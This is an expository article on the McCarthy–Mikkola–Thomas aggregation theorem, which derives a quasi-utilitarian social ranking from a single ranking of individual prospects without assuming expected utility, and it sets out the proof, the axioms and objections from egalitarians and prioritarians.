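# The McCarthy–Mikkola–Thomas aggregation theorem: Harsanyi's utilitarianism without expected utility

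## Harsanyi's theorem and what it assumes

The McCarthy–Mikkola–Thomas aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the field that studies how the good of individuals bears on the good of a group. It shows how a ranking of gambles (options with uncertain results) for a single person determines an impartial ranking of gambles that affect a whole population. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) proves one version for a fixed population and another for populations that vary in size. Both build on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

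Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare. For a long time they said little about why we should add up welfare rather than combine it in some other way. Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify the summing and no explicit statement of it in John Stuart Mill. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for it based on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

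### Ann, Bob and a coin

Suppose a population consists of two people, Ann and Bob, and a life might go in one of two ways, x or z, where x is better. McCarthy and colleagues call x and z *welfare states*. A welfare state includes everything relevant to how well off a person is. It may be a number, a list (happiness, achievement, resources), or a pairing of someone's circumstances with their tastes. A *distribution* assigns a welfare state to each person, for instance x to Ann and z to Bob. A *lottery* is a probability measure over distributions, so it is a risky option for society. Each of the following three lotteries depends on one toss of a fair coin.

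| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L_E | Ann x, Bob x | Ann z, Bob z |
| L_F | Ann x, Bob z | Ann z, Bob x |
| L_U | Ann x, Bob z | Ann x, Bob z |

Every lottery gives each person a *prospect*, a probability measure over welfare states. Under L_E, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of x or z. Their prospects are the same under L_F, and the only change is that when one of them gets x, the other now gets z. Under L_U the coin has no effect, since Ann is certain to get x and Bob is certain to get z.

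A preorder is a ranking that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive, but may leave some pairs incomparable. The *individual preorder* ranks prospects by how good they are for whoever faces them, and the *social preorder* ranks lotteries from an impartial point of view. The problem is to determine how the social preorder depends on the individual one.

### The premises and the sum

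Expected utility theory adds three axioms to a preorder, and they can apply to prospects and lotteries alike.

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. A life of achievement and a life of close friendship, say, must compare one way or the other.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q and some other gamble between them is worse. If a lively evening beats a dull one, some tiny risk of death is worth running for the lively one.
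- Strong independence: p is at least as good as p′ exactly when a mixture of p with some third option q is at least as good as the mixture of p′ with q at the same probability. If a cruise beats a hike, then "cruise on heads, stay home on tails" beats "hike on heads, stay home on tails".

Anyone who accepts all three can assign each outcome a number u so that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected u (the probability-weighted average of u) is at least as high. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

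Harsanyi's theorem also needs two principles that connect what is good for each person with what is good overall. The first, *strong Pareto*, is that two lotteries are equally good if they are equally good for everyone, and that one lottery is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Improving Ann's prospect without changing Bob's therefore makes things better overall. The second, *anonymity*, is that it doesn't matter who gets which prospect, so x for Ann and z for Bob is exactly as good as z for Ann and x for Bob.

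In the vocabulary of McCarthy and colleagues, Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem runs as follows. If the individual and social preorders both satisfy expected utility theory, and the social preorder satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, then society ranks lotteries by

V(L) = Σ_d L(d) · Σ_i u(W_i(d)),

where L(d) is the probability of distribution d under lottery L and W_i(d) is person i's welfare state in d. This is the expected value of the sum of u over persons. Working out each person's expected utility first and adding afterwards gives the same figure. With u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, all three of the lotteries above score 1, so a Harsanyi-style utilitarian is indifferent between them.

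Where the addition comes from is easier to see in a short argument that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give with pieces of fruit. Let Ann get a and Bob get b, and let z be some low welfare state. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (z, z) on tails; the other gives (a, z) on heads and (z, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or z in both, and Bob an even chance of b or z, so by Pareto the tosses are equally good. Since society obeys expected utility theory, their expected social values must match:

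½V(a, b) + ½V(z, z) = ½V(a, z) + ½V(z, b).

If we set V(z, z) to zero, then V(a, b) = V(a, z) + V(z, b), so the value of the pair is a part due to Ann plus a part due to Bob. By Pareto, society must also follow Ann's ranking of gambles whenever Bob is sure of z, so Ann's part must be her own utility times some positive weight. The same holds for Bob, and anonymity then makes the weights equal. The argument needs every combination of a and b to be available. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992. The argument uses expected utility at the social level to turn a judgment that two gambles are equally good into an equation between sums.

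Without anonymity or a common scale for Ann and Bob, the argument yields only a weighted sum. McCarthy and colleagues call this more general result Harsanyi's *social aggregation theorem* to distinguish it from the utilitarian theorem, though much of the literature uses one name for both. In Mongin's (1994) statement, if the individuals and the social observer all have expected utility functions, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then u = Σ a_i u_i + b. This Pareto condition is so weak that the weights a_i need not be positive. Each person has a separate ranking, and the theorem contains no explicit assumption about how Ann's welfare compares with Bob's. Whether it makes one tacitly has long been disputed. John Broome argued that it presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey that it lets one derive them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who thinks it does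 neither.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019), a companion paper, generalises the social aggregation theorem. It lets each person keep a separate ranking, allows infinitely many people, and drops completeness and continuity, but its version of Harsanyi's result still relies on strong independence. The 2020 paper generalises the utilitarian theorem instead. It assumes interpersonal comparisons from the outset, which allows it to drop independence as well.

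### Why the axioms are in dispute

In the companion paper, McCarthy and colleagues describe a person who cares about fame, love and money, and whose preferences violate both completeness and continuity. Completeness fails because the person finds one unit of fame and one unit of love incomparable, though they prefer two units of either to one unit of the other. Money matters only as a tiebreaker, since no amount of it makes up for a loss of fame or love. Continuity fails because fame is infinitely better than money for this person, so even a minute chance of extra fame outweighs any fortune. These preferences don't seem confused, and they satisfy strong independence, but no single real number can measure how well off the person is.

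The classic trouble for independence is a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. McCarthy and colleagues construct a version with four prospects over numerical welfare levels:

- A: level 1 for certain
- B: a quarter chance of 5, a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 1
- C: a half chance of 1, a half chance of 0
- D: a quarter chance of 5, a three-quarter chance of 0

Strong independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D, because A and B share a half chance of level 1, and replacing that half with level 0 turns A into C and B into D. Yet it is natural enough to prefer the certainty of A to B but the long shot D to C, since with C and D a bad result is likely anyway.

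This pattern can come from following a definite rule rather than from a mistake. Suppose a person squares the probability of reaching at least a given level before averaging, which gives bad results more weight than their probability alone would. A then scores 1 and B scores 13/16, while D scores 5/16 and C scores 4/16. Many theorists still regard independence as a requirement of rationality, whatever people actually choose, but others, including Lara Buchak, deny this.

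### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Another objection to Harsanyi applies even if we accept all the axioms. The theorem yields a sum of u, but utilitarians wanted a sum of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had given no reason to think u and welfare are the same quantity.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this gap with a case in which a person with welfare w has utility u(w) = √w. Total welfare is 10 whether two people have 5 each or one has 10 and the other has 0, but the sum of u is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one, so maximising that sum favours equality. This is prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and it is consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises. Sen accordingly called the result "primarily a representation theorem", as quoted by Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), who add that the criticism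 became better known after John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991. The core of the criticism, according to Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), is that expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning that it fixes only an order, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of differences also count.

Greaves thinks the objection has less substance than it seems. On this account, words like "well-being", as utilitarians used them before decision theory, never referred to one exact scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as large an improvement" had no settled meaning, so Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles. Sen, by contrast, was content to rely on introspection to judge the sizes of differences in welfare.

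McCarthy and colleagues stay neutral on who is right, but they take from the objection a lesson that Sen and Weymark did not stress. If welfare has a scale independent of gambles, a classical utilitarian who adds up welfare on that scale has said nothing about risk and is not committed to expected utility theory, so it is odd to treat independence as a fundamental axiom of the view. This is a good reason to look for a version of Harsanyi's theorem without independence, but it depends on the objection being sound. If Greaves is right, differences in welfare got their definite size from gambles, and a utilitarian who gives up expected utility will need another way to measure them.

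### One ranking for everybody

The framework makes a strong assumption of its own, that a single individual preorder applies to everyone. For any persons i and j, prospect P is at least as good for i as prospect Q is for j exactly when this preorder ranks P at least as high as Q. The preorder therefore compares Ann's prospects with each other and with Bob's.

Anyone who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one prefers will doubt that a single ranking can fit everyone, since people differ in their tastes and their attitudes to risk. Ann may like apples and avoid risks, while Bob likes strawberries and gambling. Tastes are easier to accommodate because a welfare state can include them, so that an apple for someone who loves apples is a different state from an apple for someone who does not. Attitudes to risk are harder to accommodate because they concern whole prospects, not just the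 states in which people end up.

McCarthy and colleagues offer four ways to understand the single ranking, and do not choose between them.

It may represent idealised preferences, the ones people would have with full information and perfect rationality, assuming that those preferences agree. Harsanyi argued that they would, but Broome and Philippe Mongin, among others, have heavily criticised his argument, and McCarthy and colleagues do not rely on it. It may instead represent objective facts about what is good for people, which can include satisfying their preferences. It may be the judgment of one impartial person, a social planner. Or it may be a social consensus, perhaps pooled from individual preferences and not necessarily unanimous.

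The objection about tastes and risk is strongest against the idealised-preferences reading, since only that reading requires people's own attitudes to converge. If the consensus reading includes only the comparisons on which everybody agrees, it leaves a great many pairs of prospects unranked, so anyone who insists on completeness can hardly adopt it.

The assumption is also less novel than it looks, because Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem already implies it. That theorem requires utilities that are comparable between persons, so each person's utility level in an outcome can serve as a welfare state, and expected utility then ranks prospects over those levels in the same way for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that everyone must therefore share one attitude to risk, which they find incredible. Welfare states can also be constructed without expected utility, by counting Ann in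 outcome y and Bob in outcome y′ as being in the same state whenever y is exactly as good for Ann as y′ is for Bob.

A planner who does not want to adjudicate between a society's conflicting views about welfare is still better served by the social aggregation theorem and its generalisation in the companion paper. Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem starts from a single ranking. McCarthy and colleagues do the same, but require only that the ranking be a preorder. It may be incomplete, rank some goods infinitely above others, and follow the Allais pattern. They ask how much of Harsanyi's result still holds without assuming expected utility for individuals or for society.

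## The theorem for a fixed population

When the same people exist in every outcome, the individual preorder still determines the whole social preorder. McCarthy and colleagues prove this from three axioms, assuming much less than Harsanyi did.

### The axioms

P_i(L) is the prospect that person i faces in lottery L, and Eq(P) is the lottery in which everyone faces prospect P and is certain to end up in the same welfare state as everyone else. For example, if P is an even chance of x or z, then L_E is Eq(P). L_F also gives Ann and Bob each the prospect P, but it is not Eq(P) because one of them always ends up better off than the other.

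- *Anteriority*: if P_i(L) = P_i(L′) for every person i, then L and L′ are equally good.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: Eq(P) is at least as good as Eq(P′) exactly when the individual preorder ranks P at least as high as P′.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: αL + (1−α)M and α(σL) + (1−α)M are equally good, where L and M are any lotteries, α is any rational probability, and σL is L with people's places rearranged.

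Under Anteriority, two lotteries are equally good if each person has the same prospect in both, regardless of whether one person's good luck goes along with another's. This is much weaker than Pareto, which also applies when a person's prospects in the two lotteries are different but equally good for them.

Reduction to Prospects makes the good of individuals count in favour of the social good, but it applies only when everyone is certain to have the same outcome as everyone else. It also carries incomparability over from individuals to society. If a life of achievement and a life of close friendship are incomparable for a person, then a world where everybody has the first is incomparable with a world where everybody has the second. McCarthy and colleagues know of no standard Pareto principle with this consequence.

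In Two-Stage Anonymity, αL + (1−α)M is the lottery that yields L with probability α and M otherwise. The axiom allows us to swap people's places in one branch and leave the other unchanged. Ordinary anonymity is the special case α = 1, where the swap applies to the whole lottery. Ordinary anonymity alone implies nothing about a coin toss between "x for Ann, z for Bob" and the reverse.

The theorem also requires the lotteries we compare to include every Eq(P), every rearrangement and every mixture. In an earlier working paper, McCarthy and colleagues concede that this may seem unrealistic, because some people may be able to live like kings only if others live like paupers. We therefore have to rank possibilities that no policy could bring about, as we do for other results of this kind.

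Theorem 2.2 can now be stated. Take any preorder of prospects whatever. Exactly one social preorder satisfies the three axioms, and it is the one on which

L is at least as good as L′ ⇔ p_L is at least as good as p_L′, where p_L = (1/n) Σ_i P_i(L).

Here n is the number of people and p_L is the *averaged prospect*, an equal chance of being each person in L. If Ann is certain to get x, and Bob has a one-quarter chance of x and a three-quarters chance of z, then p_L is a five-eighths chance of x and a three-eighths chance of z. McCarthy and colleagues call any social preorder of this form *quasi utilitarian*.

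The individual preorder can be any preorder whatever, including one that expresses extreme aversion to uncertainty. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas give the example of a person for whom states x and y are equally good but every gamble between them is worse than either. The theorem then implies that everyone being in x is exactly as good as everyone being in y, and that one person being in x and another in y is worse than both, because the averaged prospect is a gamble. The axioms do not exclude this view of what is good for a person, though hardly anyone would defend it.

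### The proof

In L_U, Ann gets x and Bob gets z however the coin lands. If they swap places only on tails, the result is L_F, so L_U and L_F are equally good by Two-Stage Anonymity. In both L_F and L_E, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of x or z, so L_F and L_E are equally good by Anteriority. L_U is therefore exactly as good as L_E, and Reduction to Prospects determines how L_E ranks.

The proof turns a question about dividing welfare between two people into a question about a gamble for one. For example, L_U is better than a guarantee of some middling state y for both people exactly when L_E is, and L_E is better exactly when an even chance of x or z is better for one person than a guarantee of y.

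The general proof works the same way. With n people there are n! ways to rearrange them (six for three people). L is equivalent to a mixture of n! copies of itself, each with probability 1/n!. We apply a different rearrangement to each copy, one copy at a time. By Two-Stage Anonymity, no step changes how good the whole mixture is, so the final lottery, L*, is exactly as good as L.

In L*, person i takes person j's place in (n−1)! of the n! copies, which gives i a 1/n chance of facing j's prospect. This holds for every i and j, so everyone in L* faces p_L. Everyone in Eq(p_L) faces p_L too, so by Anteriority L* is as good as Eq(p_L), and hence so is L. By the same reasoning, L′ is as good as Eq(p_L′). Reduction to Prospects then ranks Eq(p_L) and Eq(p_L′) as the individual preorder ranks p_L and p_L′.

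This shows that no other social preorder could satisfy the axioms, but we still have to check that this one does. If everyone has the same prospect in L as in L′, the averages are the same, so Anteriority holds. The average of Eq(P) is P, so Reduction to Prospects holds. Permuting people, in one branch or in all of them, doesn't change the average, so Two-Stage Anonymity holds. The axioms are therefore consistent for any individual preorder.

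Unlike Harsanyi's proof, this one never adds up utilities. It only mixes probabilities and rearranges people.

### Why a swap in one branch should not matter

The proof relies mostly on Two-Stage Anonymity, so this condition needs a good justification. One is that it follows from ordinary anonymity and strong independence. Anonymity implies that L and σL are equally good, and independence implies that mixing each with M in the same proportion should then give equally good lotteries. But this argument won't persuade anyone who doubts independence, and the theorem is meant for them too.

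McCarthy and colleagues prefer to derive it from *Posterior Anonymity*, the principle that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same probability to every pattern of welfare. A pattern records how many people are in each state but not who they are. L_U and L_F are both certain to produce one person in x and one in z, so the principle makes them equally good. Somebody who saw the results without the names could not tell which lottery had taken place.

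Posterior Anonymity entails Two-Stage Anonymity and could replace it in the theorem, because every quasi utilitarian ranking satisfies Posterior Anonymity. The probability of any set of welfare states under p_L, multiplied by n, is the expected number of people who end up in that set, and this number does not depend on which people they are.

The axioms do not imply independence, since they are compatible with the person who finds every gamble between x and y worse than either. That ranking violates independence far more severely than the Allais pattern does, and more severely than any rival to expected utility theory that decision theorists take seriously.

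### Three ways to reject the conclusion

Like Harsanyi, quasi utilitarians are indifferent between L_U, L_F and L_E, but many people are not. To compare these views numerically, let x, y and z be welfare levels of 9, 5 and 1, and suppose that each person's prospects are as good as their expected welfare. Let L_Y be the lottery that gives Ann and Bob y for certain. The formulas in the last three rows are simple examples of the views described below.

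| Social ranking by | L_U | L_F | L_E | L_Y | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Sum of the square roots of each person's expected welfare | 4 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | Two-Stage Anonymity |
| Expected total welfare, less half the expected gap between Ann and Bob | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | Anteriority |
| Expected sum of the square roots of welfare | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.47 | Reduction to Prospects |

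Each formula satisfies the two axioms it does not violate, so none of the three axioms follows from the other two.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that L_F is better than L_U. One person gets x and another gets z either way, but under L_F Bob at least has a chance. This view is *ex ante* egalitarianism, a concern for equality in people's prospects before the event, and it requires giving up Two-Stage Anonymity. Posterior Anonymity is the natural reply, but Diamond's supporters will say that a record of the final pattern omits how it came about, which is what they care about.

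One can grant part of this while keeping the axiom. John Broome proposes counting the means of allocation as part of the outcome, an idea that *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) mentions in passing. If being denied a fair chance makes Bob worse off, then his welfare state under L_U is worse than z, and a quasi utilitarian can prefer L_F. This works only if the unfairness is bad for Bob. Those who think it is bad without being bad for anyone have to reject the axiom, and with it the assumption that social value depends only on welfare.

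The economist Roger Myerson described the opposite concern in 1981. Ann and Bob have the same prospects under L_E and L_F, but L_E guarantees that they end up equal, which arguably makes it better. Anyone who agrees is an *ex post* egalitarian, concerned with equality after the event, and must deny Anteriority. The difficulty for this view is that neither Ann nor Bob has a self-interested reason to prefer L_E, since their prospects are the same in both.

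McCarthy and colleagues connect two axioms, Anteriority and Reduction to Prospects, with the idea that social judgments should respect what is good for people before the event. The usual way to express this idea is strong Pareto, or an extension of it that also covers incomparable prospects. But given Two-Stage Anonymity, the extended principle effectively forces the individual preorder to satisfy strong independence. The two axioms are the strongest version of the idea that places no constraint on the individual preorder, which is the main reason McCarthy and colleagues give for assuming nothing stronger.

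Prioritarians accept that L_U, L_F and L_E are equally good but think L_Y is better than all of them. In the table, an even chance of 9 or 1 is as good for each person as a guarantee of 5, yet the prioritarian formula ranks the guarantee higher. The social ranking is then more risk-averse than the ranking of prospects for each person, which violates Reduction to Prospects. The earlier example of prioritarianism, with u(w) = √w, was consistent with Harsanyi's premises because each person's own gambles were also ranked by expected square roots, whereas here only the social ranking uses square roots.

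Reduction to Prospects looks hardest to deny when only one person exists. If a gamble is exactly as good for Ann, the only person, as a guarantee, it is hard to see what could make the guarantee better overall. Prioritarians nevertheless say that it can be better. McCarthy and colleagues do not claim to refute them or the egalitarians, and treat indifference between L_U, L_F and L_E as part of what separates utilitarianism from egalitarianism. The theorem should therefore persuade people who already share that indifference and doubt expected utility theory, but it gives convinced egalitarians little reason to change their view.

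### The veil of ignorance

Harsanyi had already reached utilitarianism by a different argument two years before his aggregation theorem, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe this argument as a sketch of a few lines. In it, an observer must choose between social arrangements out of self-interest, without knowing which member of society they will turn out to be. If the observer thinks every identity equally likely and maximises expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also has the highest total. John Rawls later named this device the *veil of ignorance*.

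Critics have asked why a choice made in such ignorance should settle what is best overall. Theorem 2.2 makes this question less pressing because it derives the observer's ranking from axioms that don't mention an observer. The observer behind the veil faces exactly the averaged prospect p_L, so quasi utilitarians rank lotteries as the observer would. The proof also derives the equal chances, by counting rearrangements. The observer need not maximise expected utility, since the theorem allows any individual preorder. Anyone who rejects this version of the veil must therefore reject at least one of the three axioms.

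Grant and colleagues keep Harsanyi's observer but question his treatment of two kinds of lottery as interchangeable. *Accidents of birth* are the imaginary lotteries that decide who the observer will be, and *life chances* are the real lotteries that people face in life. In reply to Diamond's objection, Harsanyi argued that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual, so a further coin toss would add nothing. Grant and colleagues think the dispute about fairness depends on whether the two kinds of lottery are interchangeable.

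Let z_i be the observer's chance of being person i, and U_i(ℓ) that person's expected utility from a lottery ℓ over social outcomes. Harsanyi's observer maximises Σ_i z_i U_i(ℓ). Without the assumption that the two kinds of lottery are interchangeable, Grant and colleagues get only

V(z, ℓ) = Σ_i z_i φ_i(U_i(ℓ)),

where each φ_i is an increasing function that converts person i's expected utility into value for the observer. If the φ_i are concave, meaning that equal steps in expected utility count for less the higher up they come, the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth and would toss the coin for Ann and Bob. The table's sum of square roots of expected welfare has this form. The preference need not go that way, though. If everyone dreads real gambles and the observer hardly minds imaginary ones, the observer may prefer a society in which birth settles people's fates.

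The functions can also differ between people. If Ann is comfortable with risk and Bob is not, the observer can prefer facing a gamble as Ann to facing a similar one as Bob, even when the possible results would be as good for Ann as for Bob. McCarthy and colleagues cannot allow this preference because they use a single individual preorder and because it would conflict with Two-Stage Anonymity.

Both groups weaken Harsanyi's premises. Grant and colleagues keep independence for each kind of lottery separately but drop the equivalence between the kinds, which allows for a concern with fairness. McCarthy and colleagues drop independence but keep the indifference to fair chances. Readers who object to Harsanyi mainly because of Diamond's example will prefer the approach of Grant and colleagues, and those who object to expected utility theory will prefer Theorem 2.2.

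### The closest earlier result

Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2009 that Harsanyi's conclusion holds without continuity or independence for society, but he still assumed expected utility for individuals. The nearest predecessor of Theorem 2.2 is a theorem in *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2013). It also uses one ranking of prospects for everybody and allows that ranking to be incomplete. An earlier version, *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010), calls the averaged prospect the "per capita average lottery". Its proof rearranges people much as the proof of Theorem 2.2 does, but it only moves everyone along one place at a time, as if seated in a circle, so it needs only n copies of the lottery.

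Pivato assumes a Pareto principle, anonymity, and independence for both individuals and society, and concludes that every acceptable social ranking *extends* the ranking by averaged prospects. If p_L is better than p_L′, then L must be better than L′, but if p_L and p_L′ are incomparable, society may rank L and L′ in any way the axioms allow. Theorem 2.2 does not assume independence, yet it reaches the stronger conclusion that the social ranking must match the ranking by averaged prospects exactly.

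The extra strength comes from the part of Reduction to Prospects that transfers incomparability. This is the only one of McCarthy and colleagues' premises that does not follow from Pivato's. Pivato's axioms allow a planner to rank a world of achievers above a world of close friends even though neither life is better than the other for anyone. McCarthy and colleagues find it very plausible that the planner may not rank the worlds this way. They have a point, since it is unclear what could make one of these worlds better if it is not better for the people in it. But a planner who has to choose and wants a complete ranking to choose by has a practical reason to prefer Pivato's weaker conclusion.

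### Uncertainty without agreed probabilities

So far we have assumed that each option comes with a single agreed set of probabilities, but the proof does not require this. It only involves mixing lotteries with rational weights, rearranging people and reading off each person's prospect, so it works for any model of uncertainty in which those operations behave normally. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, we can represent an option by a convex set of lotteries (one that contains every mixture of its members), and mix two sets by mixing each member of one with each member of the other. In the framework of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, an option is an *act* that assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. For example, the winner of a horse race might determine which roulette wheel you play. We can mix two acts state by state without assigning probabilities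 to the states. This flexibility is useful when people disagree about what is likely. Several results show that if everyone, including society, maximises expected utility by their own probabilities, strong Pareto implies that they must all have the same probabilities. A common response is to agree on one description of the uncertainty before aggregating welfare. McCarthy and colleagues point out that, for their theorem, this description could be as imprecise as a set containing everybody's probabilities and all mixtures of them.

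## What the ranking for individuals implies for society

Since society ranks lotteries by their averaged prospects, the social preorder inherits much of the structure of the individual one. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the social preorder is complete, continuous or strongly independent exactly when the individual preorder is. Given the three axioms of Theorem 2.2, we therefore need to assume expected utility theory only for individuals. Strong independence alone recovers the sum of utilities, though these utilities need not be single numbers.

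### Sums without a single scale

Ranking lotteries by expected total utility requires adding utilities, averaging them and comparing the results. We can do this with real numbers or with lists of numbers. A *preordered vector space* is a collection of objects that we can add together and multiply by numbers, with a preorder whose comparisons still hold when we add the same object to both sides or multiply both sides by the same positive number.

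By Lemma 4.3, a preorder of prospects satisfies strong independence exactly when we can represent it by expected utility with values in some such space. Theorem 4.4 carries this over to society. If U(P) is the expected utility of prospect P, society ranks lotteries by

V(L) = Σ_i U(P_i(L)),

which equals the expected total of everyone's utility. The reason is short. The expected utility of p_L is the average of the expected utilities of the n people's prospects, and multiplying by n does not affect the order. When utilities are real numbers, this is Harsanyi's conclusion, but strong Pareto and expected utility for society now follow from the other premises, whereas Harsanyi had to assume both.

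The *leximin* ranking is a sum of this kind. It compares distributions by their worst-off people, then by the next worst-off if those tie, and so on. It comes from an individual ranking on which the better of two prospects is the one with the smaller probability at the lowest welfare level where their probabilities differ. This individual ranking satisfies strong independence but violates continuity, since a guarantee of level 2 beats a gamble that almost certainly yields 100 but has a tiny chance of 1. The utility of level x is a list with −1 in the place for x and 0 everywhere else, and we compare two lists at the lowest level where they differ. The lists for three people at levels 2, 2 and 9 add up to −2 at level 2. For people at 2, 3 and 3 the sum there is −1, so (2, 3, 3) is better than (2, 2, 9), even though its total welfare is lower.

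Completeness can fail as well. Suppose there are two defensible ways of weighing achievement against friendship, and one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if it has at least as much expected utility on both. Let a life of achievement score (3, 1), a life of friendship (1, 3) and a balanced life (2, 2). No two of these lives are comparable. Yet if Ann has a life of achievement and Bob has a life of friendship, their utilities add up to (4, 4), the same total as two balanced lives, so the two outcomes are equally good. Two lives of achievement add up to (6, 2), so that outcome is incomparable with the other two.

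### When bystanders change the verdict

The rule that squares the probability of reaching at least a given level, which produced the Allais pattern earlier, is an example of *rank-dependent utility*. In general, a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, turns the chance of doing at least so well into a weight. Expected utility theory is the case r(x) = x, and the squaring rule is r(x) = x². The averaged prospects of the following four distributions are the four prospects in that Allais case, so the squaring rule gives them the same scores:

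| Distribution | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 13/16 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5/16 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4/16 |

In (5, 0, 1, 1), for example, three quarters of the people reach level 1, which contributes (3/4)² = 9/16, and one quarter gains a further 4 levels, which contributes (1/4)² × 4 = 4/16.

Changing (1, 1) to (5, 0) for two people therefore makes things worse if the other two are at level 1 but better if they are at level 0, even though the change does not affect those other two. This violates *strong separability*, the principle that we can ignore unaffected people when we compare two options. Egalitarians may welcome the result. They can say that the perfect equality of (1, 1, 1, 1) is worth more than some extra welfare, but that (1, 1, 0, 0) is already unequal, so the larger total can make (5, 0, 0, 0) better.

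If n people are ordered from worst off to best off, the kth person's welfare gets the weight r((n−k+1)/n) − r((n−k)/n). For four people and r(x) = x², the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Any convex r (one that gets steeper as x rises) gives at least as much weight to the worse off as to the better off, and economists have treated rankings of this form as typical examples of egalitarianism. The extreme case, with r(x) = 0 for every x below 1, is *maximin*, which depends only on the worst-off person's welfare. But McCarthy and colleagues observe that the best-supported risk functions for real people are S-shaped, and in a large population these would favour moving welfare from the fairly well off to the even better off. That casts some doubt on the idea that people's attitudes to inequality reflect their attitudes to risk.

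In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) defends rank-weighting as a theory of justice. She holds that it is rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and that an observer behind the veil should be as cautious as is reasonable. Suppose one policy leaves 20% of people at utility 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, and another leaves everyone at 4. The unequal policy has a higher average, 4.01, but under the squaring rule it scores about 3.10, which is below the equal policy's 4. Buchak calls the view *relative prioritarianism* and places it between Harsanyi, who gave everyone's interests the same weight, and Rawls, who counted only those of the worst off.

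The view can violate strong Pareto when people face risks. Suppose Ann can have level 1 for certain or toss a coin for 4.4 or 0, while Bob gets 1 either way. Under the squaring rule, the toss is worth (1/2)² × 4.4 = 1.1 to Ann, so it is better for her than the guarantee. The averaged prospect of the toss is a quarter chance of 4.4, a half chance of 1 and a quarter chance of 0. It scores 9/16 + 3.4/16 = 0.775, against 1 for the guarantee. The toss is therefore worse overall, although it is better for Ann and makes no difference to Bob.

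### Pareto brings independence back

Other rules besides the squaring rule have the same problem. Suppose prospect P is better for a person than P′. In one lottery, a fraction α of the population faces P, in another the same people face P′, and everyone else faces Q in both. The averaged prospects are αP + (1−α)Q and αP′ + (1−α)Q. By strong Pareto, the lottery with P is better, so the individual preorder must rank αP + (1−α)Q above αP′ + (1−α)Q, as independence requires. Because α is a fraction of a finite population, the argument covers only rational values of α, and it needs populations of every finite size to cover them all.

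Proposition 4.8 generalises this argument. Suppose society's ranking is quasi utilitarian for every finite population, and any group can face any prospect while everyone else faces any other. Then if any one of Pareto, separability and independence for rational probabilities holds, so do the other two. The restriction to rational probabilities matters little in practice. McCarthy and colleagues point out that no plausible theory satisfies independence for rational probabilities but violates it for others, and that the probabilities in Allais cases are always rational.

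To match strong independence, the Pareto principle must also cover incomparable prospects. McCarthy and colleagues therefore propose *Full Pareto*, which adds a clause to strong Pareto. Suppose the members of some group all have equally good prospects under L, and likewise under L′. If L and L′ are incomparable for every member of the group and equally good for everyone else, then L and L′ are incomparable overall.

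The proviso avoids a conflict with anonymity. Suppose Ann has a life of achievement and Bob a life of friendship in one distribution, and the reverse in another. The two distributions are incomparable for Ann and for Bob, but anonymity implies that they are equally good overall.

By Theorem 4.10, Full Pareto and Two-Stage Anonymity alone make society rank lotteries by expected total utility. Full Pareto entails Anteriority and Reduction to Prospects, so together with Two-Stage Anonymity it yields the ranking by averaged prospects. Applying Full Pareto again gives independence for rational probabilities, and the ranking by expected total utility then follows as before. The result is weaker only in that the order of the utilities must respect multiplication by rational numbers, but not necessarily by all real numbers.

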